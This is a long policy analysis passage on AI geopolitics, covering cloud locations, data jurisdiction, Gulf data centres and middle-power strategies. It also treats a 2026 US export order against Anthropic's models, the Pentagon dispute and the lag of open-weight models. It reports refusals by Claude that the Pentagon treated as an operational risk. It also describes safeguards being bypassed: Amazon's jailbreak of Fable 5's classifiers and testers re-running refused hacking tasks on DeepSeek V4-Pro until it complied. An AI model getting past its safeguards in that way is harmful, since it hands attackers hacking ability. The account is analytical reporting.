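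Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the choices of third countries explain the pattern better than great-power rivalry does. Their best example is Taiwan, which imports far more from China than from the United States but hosts only American clouds. They also refine Farrell and Newman's theory. When all the hubs were American, a government's only alternative to using them was to stay disconnected, which no economy could withstand. With two sets of hubs, a government can use its authority over its own territory to refuse one and still use the other.

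The statistical evidence is too weak for this conclusion. The regression treats 316 zones as independent evidence, although they lie in only 37 countries and zones in the same country share the same trade and alliances. The leftover variation (a deviance of 110 on 32 degrees of freedom) is more than three times what independent zones should produce, and the usual correction would leave none of the associations statistically significant. When the researchers allowed each country its own baseline, the associations lost significance but kept their direction. The researchers prefer the simpler model because their sample is too small for the one with country baselines.

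The result for conflict also does not show who made the decision. Washington wants Chinese clouds out of Taiwan as much as Taipei does. The study's examples of allies with only American clouds include Finland and Sweden, but American companies had built there before the two countries joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. The count also covers general cloud services, not AI chips, and only at one point in time. Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese zones in 2023, but Amazon has since opened data centres in both.

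More recent events fit the idea that third countries have some choice. Within weeks in mid-2026, Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. "We don't want this binary choice," a former Kazakh diplomat said in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). Countries may lose the freedom to join both. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, which Washington may never have sent, telling partners that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. If Washington enforced that rule, a repeat of the cloud study might find that rivalry explained much more.

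### Whose law reaches the data

A data centre's location matters most to people concerned about the data inside it, who often confuse three kinds of data. Training data are the text, images and code from which a developer builds a model. Customers' data are the records that a hospital, bank or ministry stores with a provider or sends to a model for processing. Usage records show who asked a service for what, and when. A developer needs training data only while it builds the model, but a cloud provider holds customers' data and usage records for as long as people use the service.

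If a German hospital keeps its patients' files in Frankfurt on an American company's servers, German law applies because the building and the patients are in Germany, but American law can apply too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can let American authorities obtain data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. Scholars think China's National Intelligence Law has a comparable effect on Chinese companies. These powers depend on the company's nationality, so the hospital's provider may receive an order from Washington that German law forbids it to obey. A government can also order its own companies to stop serving a foreign customer. A brief accidental failure at one Amazon site in Virginia stopped banking apps, warehouses and home security cameras, which suggests how disruptive a deliberate and lasting cut-off could be.

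Many governments have responded with localisation laws that require certain data to stay in the country. These laws give local courts and inspectors access to the servers, let a country reach its own records even if its cables abroad are cut, and require providers to build locally to win the business. But the hospital in Frankfurt already complies with any such law, and its data are still subject to the American order. To avoid that, it would need a provider outside American jurisdiction, or encryption to which it alone held the keys. Encryption protects stored files well but helps less when an AI model has to process them, because the provider's machines normally need the contents in readable form.

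Localisation can also put data at greater risk. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved its critical government registries onto American clouds because servers at home were within range of Russian missiles. A government may also want its citizens' data kept at home so that it can spy on them.

Some states have gone further and restricted who may own the servers. Britain, France and Germany have certification schemes that in practice keep some providers out of sensitive public work. Building a domestic provider has proved harder. France launched a "sovereign cloud" in 2009 and closed it in 2020 because it never attracted enough customers to get its costs as low as those of the large American providers.

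### Harari's imperial hub

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that control of data could be a foundation of empire. Industrial empires could never bring all production to one place, he argues, because cotton fields and oil wells cannot be moved, but data can cross the world almost at the speed of light and take up little space. An imperial hub could therefore gather data from everywhere, turn them into algorithms and sell the results back to the countries that supplied the data. Harari also considers that the world may instead divide into rival digital spheres, separated by a "Silicon Curtain".

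A hub has formed, but for a different reason from the one Harari gives. His argument fits today's general-purpose models badly, because their developers trained them largely on public text and code. Cotton shipped to Manchester was no longer in Egypt, but companies in Seoul or Hangzhou can still copy a web page that a Californian company has already copied. If access to data were the main obstacle, countries with good engineers would be closer to the frontier than they are. Brookings reports a count by the South Korean science ministry in which the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. The other countries most obviously lack compute, which depends on physical equipment, as cotton spinning depended on mills. The equipment is heavy, gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, which is why American companies now look for sites abroad.

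His argument is stronger for data that nobody else can copy. A provider can use its own usage records to improve its models, which adds to the self-reinforcing growth of hubs that Farrell and Newman describe. Data from machines may matter in the same way. Brookings regards Japanese factory records as an asset that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and suggests federated training, in which a shared model learns from each plant's data without the data leaving the plant. If robots turn out to need such data, manufacturers in Japan and Germany will have something to bargain with, although they could also sign it away in a software contract.

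### Who could switch off a data centre in the Gulf

Data centres in the Gulf combine local capital and electricity with American chips and companies. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Under the plan the companies announced in May 2025, the Emirati firm G42 builds the site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain has a more independent role, buying Nvidia chips itself. Both arrangements need American export licences, and in November 2025 the US government authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

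Several parties could stop work at the Abu Dhabi site. The Emirati government controls the land and the state-owned utilities, so it could turn off the electricity, but the country would lose its investment and probably its access to later chips. OpenAI and Oracle could close a customer's account or withhold a new model. The American government could order them to do so, with immediate effect, or refuse licences for the next generation of chips, which would do gradual harm as the installed chips aged. Owning the building gives the Emirates some influence over how others use the site, but little ability to run frontier AI against Washington's wishes. Humain, which owns its chips, could keep using them for longer.

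Concentrating computing in a few very large data centres is efficient, but it also makes them good targets. Iran has no legal authority over the Gulf's data centres, but in March 2026 it struck two Amazon sites in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. It has also publicly threatened the Stargate site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million.

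Gulf investors also fund projects abroad. MGX, an Emirati fund, is backing a joint venture with France worth more than $30 billion. A data centre in France could then be subject to French inspectors, Emirati investors and, because of its chips, American licensing officials.

### What middle powers attempt

Few middle powers have the Gulf states' money or their ability to overrule local objections. Middle powers have mostly tried some mix of building their own models, pooling compute, exploiting a niche in the supply chain and quickly adopting AI developed elsewhere.

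A national model protects a country if a foreign developer withdraws its service. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* describes this as more secure than a special relationship with a superpower, but argues that catching up would probably cost too much for any one country. South Korea has done best for its size, but Brookings judges that its models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. A country with its own model also still depends on other foreign suppliers. France's leading developer, Mistral, relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

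The European Union's attempt to pool compute has moved slowly. In February 2025 the EU announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres of about 100,000 AI chips each, but it did not open the tender until July 2026. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven gigafactories. The first should start operating around mid-2028, while OpenAI's Texas site already has as many chips as one gigafactory will.

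Phillips-Robins and colleagues think delay of this kind is the main reason investors go elsewhere. They modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, counting construction, chips, electricity, tax, revenue over twelve years and the time from approval to first operation. They estimated that the data centre would be worth about $10 billion in the United States, and calculated how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

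| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at first. Electricity matters less than politicians tend to assume, because it costs less than 10 per cent of revenue. The typical project takes 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, and the ranking of countries follows these times closely. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth place to second. The Emirates normally lead the United States by 3.5 per cent, but in a scenario of prolonged war they fall 7.8 per cent behind.

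These results rest on public data and a guess about demand. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would add 8.5 per cent to a site's value, more than twice the Emirates' lead over America. A fall in the price of computing could therefore affect a site's value more than any permit. The advice to speed up grid connections and avoid public subsidies is sensible under most assumptions.

The paper's larger proposal is a "compute coalition", a loose network in which democracies build data centres in one another's countries and invest together where their supply chains are weak. America would gain sites and electricity, which are running short at home. Its allies would gain tax revenue, protection against a Gulf crisis and some influence over how operators use the sites. But Amazon would still control a data centre it owned in Finland, so the coalition would spread the hosting of compute among more countries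 while leaving American companies and their government with most of the power to deny access to it.

Niches in the supply chain give middle powers a different sort of influence. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, wafers and memory that American companies cannot do without. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that small groups of countries can gain more from combining such strengths than from pursuing independence. This position works better as a reason for Washington to be careful than as a threat, because American rules already reach some equipment that foreign firms make with American technology, and Brookings warns that open pressure would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

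Fast adoption is the cheapest course. Chatham House suggests that middle powers work with developers of smaller, more efficient models, which need less compute to train and run. The United States also offers help through the American AI Export Program. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* says the program will finance exports and integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. A country that accepts may see the benefits within a year or two, but leaving becomes harder as its data accumulate in one company's systems and its workers learn that company's tools. How much this matters depends partly on how far the best models pull ahead of the rest. Winter-Levy (2026) addresses this uncertainty with four scenarios in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*.

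Brookings wants middle powers to act together so that they keep the ability to leave. Under its approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty", they would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, and keep national control over applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care about whose law governs the operator and may pay extra for one they trust. A natural first project is Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry.

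The case is most persuasive on purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, roughly 200 times the public money available for gigafactories. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments promised a fixed share of certain purchases to one another's suppliers, those firms could borrow against the orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and binding orders from launch customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and did not produce a competitor to the American providers.

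The plan has serious gaps, most of which Brookings admits. It would need several hundred billion dollars, and the likely European and national funds amount to tens of billions. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so an American licensing decision could stall it. Each government would also have to buy a product every year that may be worse than the American one, as insurance against a cut-off that might never come. Voters and finance ministries dislike paying for such insurance until somebody has suffered the loss.

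In principle, a country could join both coalitions, using American data centres for most work and a shared alternative for services it cannot do without. The State Department's draft letter casts doubt on this, because it does not name China and its ban on "duplicative" initiatives is broad enough to cover a joint venture between Japan and Germany.

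## The June 2026 order that cut foreign access to Anthropic's models

A government that pays for its own AI is guarding against losing access to someone else's. In June 2026 users around the world lost access to Anthropic's two most capable models after the American government ordered the company to keep foreigners off them. The order stayed in force for 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model.

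### How Anthropic chose its partners

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own code before attackers got similar tools. By Anthropic's count, the organisations soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

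On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Free Press Journal names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. The new partners include Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026). Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Although it consulted the American government, Anthropic, a private company, was choosing which foreign suppliers of power, water and health care would get help first.

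A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

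### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text that Bloomberg obtained and News Times reprinted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

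Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile states would use the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest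 AI models*).

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

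Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept that ability from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a better jailbreak might have released abilities that the other models lacked.

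The government has not published the evidence that would settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but together they make the case for a worldwide ban seem weak.

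### Why a foreigner in California counts as an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. A company exports a blueprint if it posts it to France or shows it to a French engineer in California. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so two French engineers in the same office may have different rights if one of them holds a green card.

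Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick also cited a power in a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but he applied it to Britons and Canadians as well.

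The government's legal difficulty is showing that foreign access to a model counts as a "release" of technology. Someone who queries Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, and never sees the trained parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that in 2016 it explained that potential access alone does not release a technology. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make model access a release when it does not make sharing object code one.

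Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, as instructions for building a cyber weapon might be. But on that theory, the government could most easily justify a ban on dangerous answers. To stop a Canadian from using Fable 5 to edit a contract, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

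In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, evidently because it thought existing law fell short. The November rule on rented chips largely avoids this problem because BIS can rely on its authority over the chips. But a developer that runs its model on servers in the United States exports no chip that officials could attach a condition to. One customer, Legion Legaltech, challenged the June order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later.

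### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations in the United States to use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Foreigners' access to Mythos 5 now depended on whether their employer was on the list.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. A licence was no longer required, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on when the partners could have the model.

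The company had made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses harmless requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to major new models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and warn it promptly of serious misuse. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

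Anthropic's promise to warn American officials about attempted misuse gives Washington some of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Many of those customers are abroad, so its warnings will include some of what foreigners tried to do. This is much narrower than reading everyone's messages, but a foreign ministry considering Fable 5 would want to know about it.

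The order worked badly as a chokepoint because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. SWIFT knows which banks are its members, so it can exclude one country's banks without cutting off the rest. The order, however, also deprived American companies of the model that the administration was trying to protect. This gave the administration a reason to settle quickly, and Sacks wrote that it wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible.

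A future order could be more precise. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which employees, contractors and automated tools could reach the restricted models, and to prepare to block their access. If developers and their customers build such checks, the American government could cut off one country without interrupting service at home, which would make the threat of a cutoff much easier to carry out.

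### What people said and what they did

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britons from American models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American companies for China. Kahn (2026) reported Ball's and Marcus's reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

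Customers lost less than the alarm suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it yet, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. They lost only Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, for less than three weeks. Even a week's interruption would be far more serious for a hospital that had run its records on one model for three years.

Any later decision by an allied government is difficult to attribute to the order. The European Union opened its tender for AI gigafactories in July 2026, a month after the order, but it had announced the programme 17 months earlier. Chinese developers' work is similarly hard to link to the order, because Moonshot had built Kimi K2.7 before anyone lost access to Fable 5. Detecting an effect would require comparing foreign customers' spending on American and other models before and after June, and tracking where researchers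 took jobs.

Anthropic kept its models on general sale. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a further version at a price one-fifth lower. Foreign buyers can therefore get a better and cheaper model than the one they lost, but they now know that Washington can cut off their access overnight.

### Restricted access after June

OpenAI was the next developer to limit a release, after the White House asked it to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June.

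Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) says the government approved the companies, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The White House then cleared a wider launch for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

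An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary system along these lines. Developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. In July, Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path, which made the system sound less voluntary. He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive. A developer planning a launch therefore has to consider that one department can halt it by private letter.

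These delays lasted weeks, but the restrictions on the most dangerous functions have lasted longer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, it kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI has also restricted access to the cyber functions of its later model, GPT-6 Astra. Tiered access, in which some of a model's abilities are available only to selected users, is becoming normal for cybersecurity but not yet for everyday work.

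A ministry in another country can use the public version to translate documents as well as an American department can. But it has to apply to an American company, which may consult the American government, if it wants the best tools for finding security holes in its own network. The frontier premium is likely to be high for that task. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Its restrictions will matter less if those developers release their models freely.

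### The dispute with the Pentagon

The June order came during an older dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). After Anthropic let a late-February deadline pass, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. His formal decision of 3 March was narrower, barring Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk.

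Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down his use of the first, which concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

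The appeals court in Washington upheld the use of the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that the company's training shaped what the model would do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on two earlier incidents. In one, researchers at a government agency got refusals from Claude instead of answers. In the other, Anthropic complained that a military operation, if it went ahead, would breach the company's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a real operation could cost lives. Anthropic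 has challenged the ruling, but the exclusion remained in force in mid-November.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) notes that the majority's reasoning might let the government use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operations. A developer may still write conditions into its contracts, but the Pentagon can treat those conditions as a defect in the product. The government could remove Claude from the Pentagon, but the ruling does not oblige Anthropic to sell, and the government did not get Claude on the terms it wanted.

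### Whether companies are powers in their own right

Anthropic obeyed a letter from one member of the cabinet within hours, while saying publicly that the letter was a mistake. This counts against Bremmer's technopolar thesis and Suleyman's comparison with the East India Company, because Anthropic ought to be a favourable case for both. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and its product could affect the security of whole countries. But unlike the East India Company, Anthropic had no army. It relied on lawyers, and its victory in California depended on the government being prepared to obey the judges.

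The companies' strength comes from what they know. Amazon found the jailbreak, and Anthropic built the classifier that let the government end the ban. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because developers and governments have not agreed on one. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. If officials adopt the scale, the companies will have written much of the test for when a government should intervene against them. That would give them structural power in Strange's sense, which could outlast any single order.

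Kessler maintains that the government makes its own assessments, and it does have a centre that tests models. But the centre will use computing power and staff that Anthropic has agreed to provide. Regulators of aircraft and medicines also rely on manufacturers' data, and no one considers those manufacturers sovereign. AI differs in how quickly officials have to learn about each new model. A regulator that falls a year behind may be able to stop a release without knowing enough to judge whether it should.

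The episode also shows why technology companies should not be counted as a single pole. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it, yet Amazon's report led to the shutdown of Anthropic's best product. The government was working with Anthropic on Glasswing while trying to remove Anthropic's products from the armed forces. Bremmer's later idea of a fusion fits these mixed relations better than his original thesis does.

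His thesis is more convincing from abroad. A South Korean manufacturer or a German water company that wants Mythos has to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and its own government cannot order Anthropic to supply it. From their perspective, Anthropic decides who gets a capability that no local firm can yet produce. But the US government can overrule that decision, as it did ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing to their countries.

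## Open-weight models and how fast capability spreads

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers had to send every request to its servers. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it through the June order. Open-weight models are therefore the best evidence that AI might loosen control over access. How much they loosen it depends on how good they are and who makes the next ones.

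### What the holder of a copy has

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Anyone who holds the weights can adapt the model to a particular task, and the developer cannot change or discontinue that copy. But the holder can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated them until it complied.

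Having a copy of a model's weights does not give anyone the means to make the next model. Developers do not necessarily release their training data, and a licence may limit what the holder can change or pass on, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

A copy is also useless without hardware. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits, or one byte, for each parameter, the weights take up

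1.05 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 1,050 gigabytes

An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model, at 1,050 gigabytes, needs eight of them. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 for the data for conversations in progress. A service with many simultaneous users would need more chips. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the memory the model needs but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

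| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 8 | 27 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4 | 525 GB | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| Kimi K3 (at least 2 trillion parameters) | 8 | at least 2,000 GB | at least 15 |

Eight chips fit in one server and are about a hundredth of the roughly 750 at which the American rule on rented computing begins to apply. Export controls can limit how many people a country serves with such a model, but they are unlikely to stop one ministry from running it.

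People with an ordinary computer have to accept a much weaker model, such as Qwen 3.8-27B. It scores 20 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips reached the level of frontier models within a year.

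A downloaded model keeps its abilities but falls behind as developers release better ones. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ministry that downloaded a model 8 points below the frontier and never replaced it would be 22 points behind a year later, roughly the gap between the original GPT-4 of 2023 and Kimi K2.5 of January 2026.

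### Measuring the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models had lagged behind the best closed ones since 1 January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months, up from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

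The word "significantly" makes this test generous to open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11) also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

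Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. First, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testing may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form. Second, closed developers do not always release their best models. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in April, for example, but never put it on general sale.

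AISI looked only at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

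That range makes the other Chinese model in the study, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, look better than it was. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model for hacking even when it was new. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Neither Chinese model matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, two April releases that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The study's results can't be used to predict how long open models will take to match those two.

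Later cyber tests found a similar or larger lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their results do not show that the lag grew. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

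The newest general measure gives a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it looks shortest on launch day. An average over many days, as Epoch uses, is fairer.

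Extrapolating a linear trend from past results can also mislead. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed that the lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index was shrinking on a trend that would reach zero on 3 December. He did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months, although he used a different index from the same firm. Overall, the evidence suggests a lag of three to six months for general ability, and probably a longer one on difficult cyber tasks.

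### How followers catch up

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that the first open model to match the original GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, came out more than a year after it. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview introduced models that reason step by step, and DeepSeek had a capable open one four months later. Followers can move this quickly because they learn from the leader in several ways.

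Published research is the oldest of these. Z.ai's models descend from one that a group at Tsinghua University released in 2021, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives that long experience as the simplest explanation for the company's success. Rivals can build on the weights and technical reports that developers publish. But the most valuable work may no longer appear in journals. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, cites evidence that highly cited deep learning researchers are among the most likely to leave universities for technology companies.

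Distillation is more direct, since the follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. If the stronger model also shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the intermediate steps. The follower pays for the questions and the training, but avoids much of the trial and error that produced the original. Many in the industry think Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, though several of them deny it.

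Developers of closed models have begun to protect them from copying. Anthropic described stronger protections in October, and several companies now hide their models' reasoning. Ordinary safeguards may also help, because copiers can't train on exploits that a model refuses to write. That could be one reason Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest hacking tasks.

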